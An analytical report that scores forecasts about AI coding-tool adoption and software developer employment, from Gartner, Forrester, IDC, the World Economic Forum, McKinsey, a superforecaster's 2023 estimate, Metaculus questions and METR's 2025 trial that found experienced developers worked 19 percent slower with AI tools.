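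By 2025, 91 percent of developers were relying on AI coding tools, according to IDC (2025). By that figure, adoption had passed all three of Gartner's thresholds within months of the latest forecast, three years early. Other surveys give lower numbers. In a 2025 survey of developers by the research firm Forrester, 48 percent used AI for coding and 47 percent for testing (*Predictions 2026*). Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since a developer who uses an assistant once a week might count as a user in one survey and not in another.

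The forecast of 50 percent by 2027 counts as **met**, more than a year early, because even the lower survey comes within 2 points of it and use was rising quickly. Both forecasts for 2028 are **still open** but likely to come true.

Gartner also beat the naive benchmark. By its own starting figures, use rose about 4 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2024, and another four years at that pace would have brought it to about 30 percent in early 2028. Gartner correctly expected a sharp acceleration but underestimated it. In 2025 it also claimed that developers would move from writing code to directing AI systems that write it, but it gave no number, so this claim can't be scored in the same way.

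### Forrester on productivity and replacement

In its annual predictions for 2023, Forrester forecast that AI-enhanced tools would generate 10 percent of the world's code. The firm called this "overly cautious" in *Predictions 2024* but did not give the actual share. Forrester is probably right that its forecast was too low, but the forecast is **not scorable** without a measured share.

Forrester predicted that AI tools would raise productivity across the whole software development process by 15 to 20 percent in 2024. It expected coders to gain 20 to 50 percent on average, testers 15 to 20 percent, and everyone else on a product team more than 10 percent.

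In Forrester's own 2024 survey, developers said they spent about 24 percent of their time coding. Out of every 100 hours of work, coding 20 percent faster would cut the coding time from 24 hours to 20, and coding 50 percent faster would cut it to 16. Overall output would then rise by only 4 to 9 percent, so a gain of 15 to 20 percent would also require faster design, testing and planning.

The productivity forecast is **not scorable**. Trials can time developers on particular tasks, but no statistical series measures the productivity of whole development teams, and Forrester didn't name one.

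The 24 percent figure was also the basis of Forrester's best-known prediction for 2025. *Predictions 2025* said that at least one organisation would try to replace half its developers with AI and fail. A tool that did all the coding instantly would free only 24 percent of developers' time, so a firm that dismissed half of them would have too few left to do the remaining work. That reasoning is sound if AI helps mainly with code, but by the following year nearly as many developers in Forrester's survey used it for testing as for coding.

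The prediction was in effect advice to clients not to try this, and as a forecast it was almost certain to come true. If 10,000 large organisations each had a one in 1,000 chance of trying and failing, on average ten would do so, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. One documented case would be enough to grade the prediction as met, but a company has little reason to announce such a failure, and no search could establish that there wasn't one. The prediction is therefore **not scorable**.

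Forrester later published *Don't Fire Your Developers!*, in which an analyst acknowledges that companies seemed to be freezing the hiring of developers or dismissing them. But in 17 interviews and hundreds of client conversations, the analyst found no technology leader who said they were looking to fire developers. Leaders may be reluctant to admit to such plans, and a company can also shrink its team by not replacing people who leave, a pattern Hosseini and Lichtinger found among junior staff.

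Forrester predicted that in 2026 enrolment in computer science degrees would fall by 20 percent and the time it takes to hire a developer would double. It repeated the hiring figure in its official release. Both predictions are specific enough to test, but they are **still open** because complete figures for the year are not out. A longer hiring time would not prove that developers were scarce, since an employer with hundreds of applicants can also take a long time to choose. Forrester's own explanation is that employers will hold out for people who understand how whole systems fit together.

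### Why the adoption forecasts did better

The firms' forecasts about tools were too cautious, while their clearest failures about jobs came from expecting too much change. IDC expected a widening shortage of developers just before hiring slumped, and Sondergaard expected machines to take a third of all jobs.

The share of developers who use a tool can't exceed 100 percent, and it rarely falls once the tool is cheap and useful. Developers can start using it in an afternoon, often without asking permission. Forecasters can also survey developers every year and correct a forecast that is falling behind, as Gartner did twice in twenty months.

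The number of unfilled jobs is much harder to predict. It depends on interest rates, customers' budgets, pay, and the choices of students who will graduate years later. It is also a small difference between two large numbers, the demand for developers and the supply. With JetBrains' count of 20.8 million developers and IDC's shortage of 4.0 million, a 10 percent error in demand would change the shortage by about 60 percent.

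Adoption forecasts are also easier to get right, because "will use AI code assistants" covers both developers who occasionally accept a suggested line and those who hand over whole projects. These uses have very different implications for employment. Between early 2023 and 2025, the share of developers using these tools rose from under 10 percent, by Gartner's figures, to 91 percent, by IDC's. Over roughly the same period, developer jobs in the United States grew slowly and programmer jobs fell quickly. Predicting those changes from adoption would also have required a forecast of how much more software customers would buy, and none of these firms published one alongside its job forecasts.

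## Employers' own expectations in the World Economic Forum and McKinsey surveys

Consultancies mostly forecast hiring from the outside. Another method is to ask employers, who make the hiring decisions and should know their own plans. The World Economic Forum, whose members include many of the world's largest companies, has done this since 2016 in its *Future of Jobs* reports. In 2025 McKinsey asked organisations how AI would change their headcount, and in 2026 it asked what had happened.

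The Forum's respondents were right that employers would want more software developers and data scientists, though hiring at the time already suggested this. Respondents to both surveys expected automation to advance much faster than it did.

### From a few hundred companies to the whole world

Each Forum survey asks senior executives, about half of them from human resources, which kinds of jobs they expect to grow or shrink at their company over the next four or five years. The Forum then scales up the answers.

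| Edition | Companies | Their workers | Target year | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 13.5 million | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.0 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 313 | 15.1 million | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 291 | 7.7 million | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |

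The first edition of the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecast job gains and losses by multiplying the average growth that respondents expected in each job family by the number of people working in it. For example, respondents expected office and administrative jobs, which employed about 96.9 million people, to shrink by 4.91 percent. That gave a loss of 4.76 million jobs, two thirds of all the losses forecast. The calculation left out China because the Forum had no comparable occupational data for the country's 770 million workers.

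*The Future of Jobs Report 2018* changed the World Economic Forum's method. Each company estimated what share of its staff worked in growing, stable and declining roles, and what those shares would be in 2022. The Forum then applied the shares to the International Labour Organization's figures for employment outside farming in both years, counting only the jobs it attributed to large businesses.

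The newer method picks up much more change. Suppose a company planned to cut 100 secretaries and hire 100 other office workers. In the 2016 edition these changes would have cancelled out, because both jobs belong to the same family of occupations. From 2018 they could count as 100 jobs lost and 100 gained. The tenfold rise in forecast losses between the two editions is therefore poor evidence that executives had become more worried.

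In 2018 the companies in the sample expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The worldwide totals are about 76 times larger. At that ratio, if one company with 100,000 workers had expected to cut 10 percent of them instead of 5 percent, the worldwide loss would have risen by about 380,000 jobs.

The totals also depend on how fast the Forum assumes that employment will grow. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), companies expected declining roles to fall from 15.4 to 9 percent of their staff by 2025, and emerging roles to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 percent. The fall of 6.4 points is larger than the rise of 5.7 points, yet the Forum forecast more jobs gained than lost. If it used the 2018 method, the published numbers reveal why. Let *N* be the workforce in 2020 and *M* the workforce in 2025, both in millions:

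Jobs lost: 0.154 × N − 0.09 × M = 85

Jobs gained: 0.135 × M − 0.078 × N = 97

The solution is roughly *N* = 1,470 and *M* = 1,570, so the workforce would have to grow by about 7 percent. With no growth, the same company answers would give a net loss, with 94 million jobs lost and 84 million gained. The Forum's forecast of a net gain would then come from the assumed growth in employment.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) became known for the claim that 23 percent of jobs would change by 2027. The Forum surveyed 803 companies in 45 economies (Zahidi, 2023, *Preface*). Workplace Insight's *Around a quarter of jobs will shift over the next five years* reports that the Forum scaled their answers up to 673 million jobs. The 23 percent figure adds the 69 million jobs gained to the 83 million lost and divides the sum by 673 million, so it is not the share of workers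 who were expected to lose their jobs.

### Why nobody can check the totals

The Forum's worldwide totals for 2020, 2022 and 2025 are **not scorable**, because labour statistics count the people in each occupation and the Forum's categories are not occupations. In 2018 general and operations managers appeared on all three of its lists, as stable, growing and redundant, because companies in different industries gave different answers. There is no way to decide which of those managers to count as displaced.

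The cause of the losses also varied between editions. In 2020 the Forum attributed the 85 million expected job losses to a new division of labour between people and machines. The 2016 total covered every cause respondents had in mind, and they expected geopolitical instability to harm employment more than AI would. Only 7 percent of them named AI as a main trend in their industry.

The pandemic adds another difficulty because it struck in the target year of the first forecast and during the 2020 survey, which 24 percent of companies had answered by 23 March.

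The Forum has acknowledged some of these limits. In 2016 it hoped its figures would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong", and in 2018 it advised readers to treat the totals with caution. Its 2023 forecast for 2027 and its 2025 forecast for 2030 are **still open**, and their totals will be just as hard to check.

### How the technical roles fared

In 2016 the Forum forecast that computer and mathematical jobs would grow 3.21 percent by 2020, with most of the growth among data analysts and software developers. It called this a compound growth rate, which usually means growth per year, but applied it only once, to get 405,000 new jobs on a base of 12.6 million. Applying it every year for five years would have given 17 percent growth, or about 2.2 million jobs.

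Growth in the United States, the country with the best data in this report, was much faster than forecast. The number of applications developers rose by 6 percent between May 2017 and May 2018. Some computer occupations shrank, including programmers, but the whole group still grew faster than total American employment, which rose by 13 percent between 2012 and 2022. The forecast is **partly met** because it got the direction right but predicted far too little growth. Growth could have been slower in the other countries, but the United States employs so many of these workers that this is unlikely to make the forecast accurate.

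In 2018 and 2020 the Forum listed roles expected to grow, without forecasting how much each would grow. Both lists included data analysts and scientists, AI and machine learning specialists, and software developers. On American figures, both years' predictions for developers and data scientists were **met**. The number of developers and testers together grew by 23 percent from 2019 to 2022, the number of developers alone grew by 24 percent from 2021 to 2025, and the number of data scientists was still rising in 2025.

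The forecast for AI specialists is **not scorable** with the same data, because the official American classification has no such occupation.

Anyone could have made the successful forecasts by looking at recent hiring. The 2018 edition includes LinkedIn data on how each role's share of new hires changed between 2013 and 2017. Software engineers were among the ten fastest-rising roles in all eight regions and all eight industry groups. The executives were probably describing a trend they could already see, which is a reasonable way to forecast but no better than the naive benchmark.

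The Forum's lists also did not predict the decline in computer programming jobs, which fell by more than half in the United States between 2019 and 2025. The lists have no separate entry for programmers, but may include them in the broad category of software and applications developers. The forecast of growth in that category holds either way, since American employers added more developers than they lost programmers.

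### How much work machines do

The Forum has also asked companies what share of their work machines do now and what share they expect machines to do in about five years. It has repeated the question, so earlier expectations can be checked against later answers.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Expected share | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% | 2022 |
| 2020 | about 33% | 47% | 2025 |
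| 2023 | 34% | 42% | 2027 |

Companies surveyed by the World Economic Forum in 2018 expected the share of work done by machines to rise 13 points in four years. It rose 5 points in five years, so the forecast for 2022 **missed**. The 2020 forecast almost certainly **missed** too, because the share rose only 1 of the expected 14 points between the 2020 and 2023 surveys. The World Economic Forum reports that companies then lowered their expectations to 42 percent by 2027, the level that companies in 2018 had expected to reach by 2022.

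This compares executives' opinions with other executives' opinions. Nobody measures the hours of work that machines do, and different companies answered each time. The 2018 and 2020 figures are shares of the hours spent on tasks, while the 2023 figures are shares of tasks. But companies' own reports are the evidence most likely to make their earlier plans look good, and even those reports show that automation was slow.

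### McKinsey's before-and-after question

McKinsey's surveys allow a more direct comparison of employers' expectations with what happened. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32 percent of respondents to its survey of June and July 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. In the 2026 survey, published in August, 14 percent reported that AI had done so, and two thirds reported little or no change.

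The 2025 answer **missed** as a forecast of how many organisations would cut jobs, since the expected share was more than twice the reported one. The two groups may not be the same organisations, so a different mix of companies could explain part of the gap. McKinsey's summary omits the number of respondents and the full wording of the questions.

If the same organisations had answered both surveys, then of the 32 in every 100 that expected a cut, at most 14 would have been right and at least 18 wrong. The number of wrong forecasts would probably be higher than 18, because some organisations that expected no change must have made cuts.

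The percentages count organisations, not jobs. A company that removed ten posts has the same weight as one that removed 10,000, so the 14 percent doesn't show how many people lost work. It could also be too high or too low. Some managers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Others may have used AI to avoid hiring, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found among companies that took on fewer junior staff, and would report no change in headcount.

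Respondents became more confident after the miss. In 2026, 39 percent expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year, 43 percent expected little or no change and 10 percent expected an increase. This forecast is **still open** pending the 2027 survey.

### Why managers might expect too much

The simplest explanation is that managers report plans, which tend to run late. A company that wants to cut staff with AI has to choose a system, connect it to its own data, check its output and reorganise the remaining work. Any of these steps can take longer than expected, and hardly anything makes the process faster than planned. Developers can start using a coding assistant without these steps, which may be why Gartner's forecasts about those tools were too low while executives' forecasts about headcount were too high.

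Managers may also have reasons to sound ambitious. They face no penalty for a wrong answer in a survey, and someone in charge of strategy may not want to admit that the company has no plans for AI. The Forum promised confidentiality in 2016 but asked respondents for their names and job titles, which may have encouraged them to give the company line.

The companies that answer may also be unusual. In 2016 only 15 percent of the 2,450 companies the Forum targeted responded, and those with big plans for their workforce may have been more willing to take part, which could inflate the Forum's totals. This explains McKinsey's gap less well, because AI enthusiasts should be as common among the people reporting results as among those making predictions, unless the mix of respondents changed between the two years.

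Defenders can argue that the executives were right about the direction of change but wrong about its timing. Machines' share of work rose between 2018 and 2023, and some organisations cut jobs because of AI. Systems on sale in 2026 can also do far more than those of 2025, which gave respondents a reason other than wishful thinking to raise their expectations.

That defence is fair to the executives but makes their forecasts much less useful. A worker deciding whether to retrain needs to know if a job will disappear in one year or in ten, and a forecast whose date keeps moving can never be shown to be wrong. It is also less certain whether jobs will rise or fall in technical work than in clerical work, since the same kinds of executives expected companies to employ more developers.

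McKinsey's next survey can partly show whether respondents overestimate cuts or just expect them too early. If they overestimate as much as they did in 2025, about 17 percent of organisations will report cuts in 2027, but if they were only a year early, the share should be much closer to 39 percent.

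## A superforecaster's 2023 estimate of computer jobs in 2025

Jonathan Mann predicted in *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* (2023), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that the United States would have 5.5 percent more computer and mathematical jobs in 2025 than in 2023. The actual rise was 1.6 percent. Mann published every step of the calculation, which consultancies and employer surveys rarely do, so it is easier to see why the forecast was too high.

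Mann works in cybersecurity and is a Superforecaster, a title that the company Good Judgment gives to forecasters with unusually accurate records. The essay specified OEWS as its data source in advance and used a broad occupational group, "computer and mathematical occupations," which includes help desk staff, network administrators, data scientists and actuaries as well as developers. Software developers made up 32 percent of the group in May 2025.

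### How Mann reached 5.5 percent

Mann first estimated a baseline for how much employment would grow if large language models (LLMs) did not exist. Computer and mathematical jobs had grown by about 2.6 percent a year over two decades, or a little over 5 percent every two years. Mann lowered the two-year figure to 4 percent because of higher interest rates, recent layoffs and an uncertain economy.

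Mann next estimated the effects of LLMs from three inputs. The first was adoption, the share of developers who would use LLMs for most of their programming by 2025. About 1.2 million people had signed up for the preview of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Mann guessed that half of them used it for work and that a quarter of those were in the United States, or 150,000 people, about 3.5 percent of developers. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as smartphones did between 2005 and 2015. Mann fitted the Copilot figure to a curve of that shape and estimated adoption at about 10 percent in mid-2023 and 55 percent in 2025, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.

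The second input, integration, was Mann's estimate of how far businesses would have changed their plans to suit the new tools by 2025. Computer workers stay with an employer for four years on average, and Mann assumed that business practices take about as long to change. Half of that time would pass by 2025, but organisations are slow, so Mann used 35 percent.

The third was productivity. Research by GitHub had found that developers coded 55 percent faster with an assistant, and Mann estimated that they spend about 45 percent of their time coding. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 25 percent. Four developers could then do the work of five, and each unit of work would cost 20 percent less.

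Mann estimated three long-run effects and scaled them down to 2025:

| Part | Long-run effect | Scaled by | Effect by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | +4% |
| Jobs in new industries | +10% | integration (0.35) | +3.5% |
| Extra demand in existing industries | +5% | adoption × integration (0.19) | +1% |
| Displacement | −15% | adoption × integration (0.19) | −3% |

Mann based the 10 percent for new industries on machine learning, which by then accounted for about a tenth of developer roles, and the 5 percent for extra demand on an assumed elasticity. He estimated displacement from bank tellers. Cash machines could do about 60 percent of a teller's work, and he expected teller jobs to end up 45 percent below their peak, so replacing each 1 percent of the work would eliminate 0.75 percent of the jobs. If LLMs could replace 20 percent of developers' labour, the same ratio gives a loss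 of 15 percent of developer jobs.

The four parts add up to 5.5 percent. Mann's footnote multiplies them instead, with nearly the same result:

1.04 × 1.035 × 1.01 × 0.97 = 1.0545

The three AI effects cancel out in the long run (10 + 5 − 15 = 0). They add about 1.5 points by 2025 only because Mann scaled the new jobs by integration alone, reasoning that everyone at a company built around LLMs already uses them. But these companies need customers, so their hiring depends on how many other firms have adopted the technology. If Mann had scaled all three effects the same way, the forecast would have been about 4 percent.

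### The score

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* put the group at 5,177,400 jobs. Two years later the bureau counted 5,260,110, about 83,000 more. Mann's forecast implied a rise of about 285,000.

| Method | Change, 2023–25 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mann's forecast | +5.5% | 3.9 points too high |
| Past trend continues | +5.3% | 3.7 points too high |
| Mann's baseline without AI | +4.0% | 2.4 points too high |
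| Same share of all jobs | +2.4% | 0.8 points too high |
| No change | 0% | 1.6 points too low |
| Actual count | +1.6% | |

A prediction of no change came closer to the actual number than the forecast or the historical trend did. Assuming the group's share of all jobs would stay the same came closer still, but anyone using that method in 2023 would have had to guess how fast total employment would grow. That calculation also relies on the Bureau's state and city figures, which imply that the group held about 34.1 of every 1,000 jobs in May 2023.

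Sampling error can't account for the gap, because the Bureau put the relative standard error of the 2023 count at 0.2 percent. OEWS pools three years of surveys, so some changes in the job mix between 2023 and 2025 may not show up yet, but unmeasured growth large enough to make the forecast correct is very unlikely.

The forecast is **partly met**. Mann's main conclusion, that LLMs would not cause mass displacement by 2025 and that the number of jobs would keep growing, was correct. The estimate of how much it would grow was off by a factor of more than three.

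Mann gave a range for adoption but not for the final figure. Putting 35 percent adoption into the formula gives growth of 6.3 percent, and 75 percent adoption gives 4.8 percent. The outcome was far below both, so uncertainty about adoption, the only kind Mann quantified, accounts for little of the error.

A forecast about pay in the same occupations did better. Eight forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will be the median annual wage for computer and mathematical occupations* (2023). Their combined median for 2025 was $113,900, with a middle range of about $102,000 to $129,000. The Bureau's median of $52.54 an hour in May 2025 comes to about $109,300 a year, which is inside that range and 4 percent below the forecasters' median, so this forecast is **met**. The test was easier, though, because forecasters could revise their answers until the end of 2025.

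### Whether the baseline or the AI terms failed

The job count is a single number, and many combinations of baseline and AI effect would produce it.

| Assumption | Growth without AI | Net effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mann's forecast | +4.0% | +1.4% |
| Outcome, if Mann's baseline was right | +4.0% | −2.3% |
| Outcome, if Mann's AI terms were right | +0.2% | +1.4% |
| Outcome, if AI slowed growth by 3 points a year | +8.0% | −5.9% |

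The last row uses the gap that Crane and Soto estimated for coders, a group of similar size but different membership. That gap would mean the group would have grown by almost 4 percent a year without AI, which is hard to reconcile with what was happening to employers. In Crane and Soto's payroll data, employment in industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders grew by 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 4.7 percent a year during it, then shrank by 1.0 percent a year after ChatGPT's release. Software publishing went from growing by almost 9 percent a year before the pandemic to no growth.

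In their household-survey estimate, industry growth explains much less of the slowdown. Annual growth in coder employment slowed by 3.9 points after ChatGPT's release, and 3.2 points remain after adjusting for industry growth. The two results are hard to reconcile, since nearly half of coders work in the industries that stopped growing. The payroll sample is far larger, so it is better evidence about the industries themselves.

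The payroll data also suggest why Mann's baseline was too high. Coder-heavy industries hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, then kept employment flat, so their growth from 2020 to 2025 was about what the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Mann's average of 2.6 percent a year may have been sound over the long run, but it was bound to overshoot when applied from the top of a boom. Some warning was already visible, as advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Mann took a little over one percentage point off the trend in response.

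The timing also points to the baseline. The group grew by only about 0.3 percent in the year to May 2024 and by 1.3 percent in the year after. If AI had been the main cause of the slow growth, growth should have been slower in the second year, when the tools were better and more people used them. Crane and Soto found that the gap between coders and their industries widened significantly only in mid-2024.

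Of the three AI effects, only the new industries can be checked, and Mann's figure for them, 3.5 percent or about 181,000 new jobs by 2025, looks too high. Crane and Soto put employment at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together at under 15,000, and multiplied by six to allow for start-ups and the AI groups of larger companies. The result is at most 90,000 people, or 1.7 percent of Mann's group, and many of them are not coders or had their jobs before 2023. Mann's category is somewhat wider, since it covers any business that LLMs made possible. Replacing 3.5 percent with 1.7 lowers the forecast to 3.6 percent, which is still two percentage points too high.

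There are no statistics on how many jobs cheaper software created or how many jobs AI assistants displaced, so the other two effects can only be judged by their inputs. The estimate of 55 percent adoption was reasonable because it falls between Forrester's and IDC's survey figures for 2025, although neither figure measures how many developers used AI for most of their work. There is no agreed measure of integration.

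The productivity figure contains an arithmetic slip. If coding takes 45 of every 100 working hours and assistants make it 1.55 times as fast, coding time falls to 29 hours and overall output rises by 19 percent. If they cut coding time by 55 percent, output rises by 33 percent. Mann's 25 percent lies between the two. Controlled trials of the tools have since given mixed results.

Mann also estimated these inputs for developers and then applied them to everyone in the group, but developers, programmers, testers and web staff together held only 41 percent of the jobs. A help desk worker gains little from a coding assistant.

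### Elasticity and the demand for software

Extra demand was the smallest of the AI effects in Mann's estimate, but the assumption behind it matters most for the years after 2025. Published estimates of the elasticity of labour demand run from −0.15 to −0.7, and well-paid occupations tend to be nearer −0.15. Mann had no good data for developers and chose −0.25, which means that a 20 percent fall in the cost of work would raise demand for it by 5 percent.

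That extra demand does not mean 5 percent more developers, because each of them now produces more. Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by *a*, and the price of software falls in proportion. If the elasticity of demand for software is −*e*, customers buy *a*^*e* times as much software, and the number of developers changes by a factor of:

*a*^*e* / *a* = *a*^(*e* − 1)

With Mann's productivity gain, *a* is 1.25:

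| Elasticity | Software bought | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +6% | −15% |
| −0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| −1 | +25% | no change |
| −1.5 | +40% | +12% |
| −2 | +56% | +25% |

(The first row has 6 percent where Mann has 5 because the formula compounds small changes.)

Jobs grow only if the elasticity is more negative than −1. At −0.25, AI would eventually remove 15 percent of developer jobs even after customers bought more software. Mann's displacement figure is also 15 percent, but Mann then added the 5 percent for extra demand. That probably counts the demand response twice, because the teller figure comes from the number of jobs left after banks had adjusted to cheaper branches and so already includes any extra business.

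The teller comparison has a second weakness. Crane and Soto re-examined census data from 1980 to 2012 and found that teller numbers stayed roughly flat for much of that time, but would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank staff. Growth in banking hid the effect of the machines. Mann measured the fall from the 2007 peak, about thirty years after cash machines came into wide use, so the 45 percent also includes the effect of online banking.

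In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, the economist Bessen (2026) argues that demand for software is much more elastic than Mann assumed. From 2022 to 2025, real US software output grew about 9.3 percent a year, and output per developer grew 6.0 percent a year, up from 3.9 percent between 2003 and 2022. If prices fell in line with productivity, those figures imply an elasticity of about −1.5.

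However, productivity here is output divided by the number of developers, so if output grows faster than productivity, the number of developers must have grown, whatever the reason. Bessen's two rates imply that it grew 3.1 percent a year, close to the 3.2 percent a year in the OEWS count from May 2022 to May 2025. The rates are therefore another way to measure the growth in jobs, not an explanation of it. Customers may have bought more software because it was cheaper, but a growing economy or the rush to invest in AI could have had the same effect.

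The longer record is better evidence for Bessen. Output per developer rose by 150 percent from 2003 to 2025. With an elasticity of −0.25 and nothing else adding to demand, that would have cut the number of developers by about half, but the number grew. Other developments, such as smartphones and cloud computing, also raised demand for software in those years, but their effect would have had to be very strong to offset that loss.

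A better elasticity would not have made the 2025 forecast accurate. Changing only the elasticity, from −0.25 to −1.5, gives growth of about 10 percent in Mann's formula.

Demand for software may not stay elastic. Bessen gives the example of cloth. During the nineteenth century, automation removed most of the labour per yard, but employment grew because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much.

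Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think any such ceiling is a long way off. Farm machinery destroyed farm jobs because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold. They also doubt that AI can replace the people who decide what to build and answer for the result. Their argument about the present is strong. Their forecast that more capable AI will not change the situation has no date, so it is **not scorable**.

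For 2030, Mann suspected that LLMs would have significantly transformed software development and that demand for human developers might start to fall. Mann said this part of the forecast had no formal model behind it. It is **not scorable** either.

### Metaculus's forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2035

Mann published his arithmetic but no probabilities, whereas the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which Metaculus launched in April 2026, mainly publishes probabilities. Dozens of people each give a full probability distribution for the change in the number of software developers since 2025, and the site combines these into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus also pays five Pro Forecasters, chosen for their record on at least 75 scored questions, who must explain their reasoning.

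| Target year | Median, 5 June 2026 | Median, 5 December 2026 | Middle half of the distribution, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −1.0% | −1.4% | −6.5% to +2.5% |
| 2030 | −7.9% | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% |
| 2035 | −8.1% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

The June figures come from an earlier copy of the Metaculus dashboard. The medians changed little in six months, but the forecasters came to see rapid growth as much less likely. In June they gave a one in four chance that developer jobs would grow by more than 25 percent by 2035. By December they gave the same chance to growth of more than 5 percent. They therefore think the 10 percent growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for the same decade is unlikely.

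Earlier changes in the forecasts were larger. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that, at the launch, forecasters expected the three most vulnerable occupations, which included developers, to shrink by an average of 17.2 percent by 2035. In December, the average forecast for the same three was a decline of about 10 percent. A few dozen people can shift a median a lot, so small monthly changes mean little.

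The forecasters' reasons reflect the disagreement between Mann and Bessen over elasticity. One factor Metaculus lists for growth is that cheaper software makes more projects worthwhile. The factors against include developers' high pay, which gives employers a reason to replace them, and how quickly software teams adopt AI. Nathan Metzger, a Pro Forecaster quoted by Metaculus, says developers have almost no chance of legal protection. Another, Patrick Molgaard, expects displacement to lag behind what AI can do, because the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half even after their task was obsolete. The number of developers would have to fall that fast to halve by 2030, and the forecasters give a one in four chance to a fall of more than 22 percent.

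They also expect developers' median hourly pay to rise 3.9 percent by 2030 and 9.7 percent by 2035. Falling demand would normally hold pay down, but if employers mostly stop hiring beginners, the median rises even when nobody gets a raise, because fewer low-paid developers are counted.

Metaculus will settle the developer questions with OEWS counts, using the 2025 occupation definitions. The May 2027 count should come out around spring 2028. Because OEWS pools several years of survey data, a sudden cut in developers' share of jobs would only partly show up in the published figure, so forecasters should predict that figure rather than the true one.

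The questions are only about the number of developers, so jobs lost to a recession would count the same as jobs lost to AI. To separate the two, the site also asks a version of its total employment question that assumes AI stops improving on benchmarks. In December the median for 2035 was +0.7 percent on that version and −2.2 percent on the ordinary one. The Hub's main page has shown −4 percent for the ordinary question, so the gap depends on when the figures were taken. The site has no such pair of questions for developers.

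The rewards for accuracy are small and distant. The tournament behind the Hub has 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes, and Metaculus will pay the $20,000 for its long-range questions in 2036. Many people forecast there to build a track record, but a forecaster who loses interest in 2027 has little reason to update a 2035 estimate.

An older Metaculus question, *What will be the global number of full time programmers* (2024), will be harder to settle. The median forecast, from 16 forecasters, is that the number will be 91.5 percent of its 2024 level by 2030. Nobody officially counts the world's programmers, so whoever settles the question will have to choose among private estimates.

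All these forecasts are still open, and the 2027 question will be the first test. If developer jobs keep growing at their latest rate of 2 percent a year, they will be up 4 percent by then, above the middle half of the forecast. The Bureau's projection, spread evenly over the decade, implies a rise of about 2 percent. In that case, predicting no change would be more accurate than the forecasters' median, as it was than Mann's estimate.

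## What experts expected coding tools to do in a controlled trial

Mann's forecast of computer jobs relied on GitHub's finding that developers code about 55 percent faster with an AI assistant. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial of coding tools on real work. While the trial was still running, METR asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result. Both groups expected the tools to cut working time by more than a third. Instead, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

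### How the trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

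Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and split any that would take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

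METR estimated the effect with this equation:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F*

*T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's advance estimate of the time without AI. Including *F* adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. The estimated slowdown is 34 percent from the raw averages and 19 percent after the adjustment (β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 = 1.19).

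The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain, and 16 people are too few to show how developers in general would have done.

### The forecasts and their scores

METR collected forecasts from 34 economists, mostly academics and PhD students, and 54 machine-learning experts from leading AI companies and universities. It sent them a description of the trial, an explanation of open-source work and AI coding tools, and a table with the age, size and popularity of each project. It also told them how it had recruited the developers and how many had used such tools before.

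Each expert gave one number, the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, so an answer of 2 meant that AI would halve the time. METR paid for accuracy:

Payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast ratio)²), but never less than zero

METR offered about a third of the experts up to $100 for an accurate forecast and the rest up to $50. The actual ratio of time without AI to time with AI was 1/1.19, or 0.84. Under the $50 maximum, an expert who forecast no change (a ratio of 1) would have earned about $49, and one who forecast 38 percent less time (a ratio of 1.61) would have earned $20. Anyone who expected a saving of more than about 46 percent, as at least a quarter of each group did, would have earned nothing.

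| Who | Change in time | Time for a 100-minute task | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 61 minutes | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes | 57 points |
| Developers, before the work | −24% | 76 minutes | 43 points |
| No change (naive benchmark) | 0% | 100 minutes | 19 points |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes | |

All three forecasts **missed**. They predicted the wrong direction and were much less accurate than the naive benchmark. Even if the true effect was at the favourable end of the interval, 2 percent more time, the economists' forecast was off by 41 percentage points and the developers' by 26.

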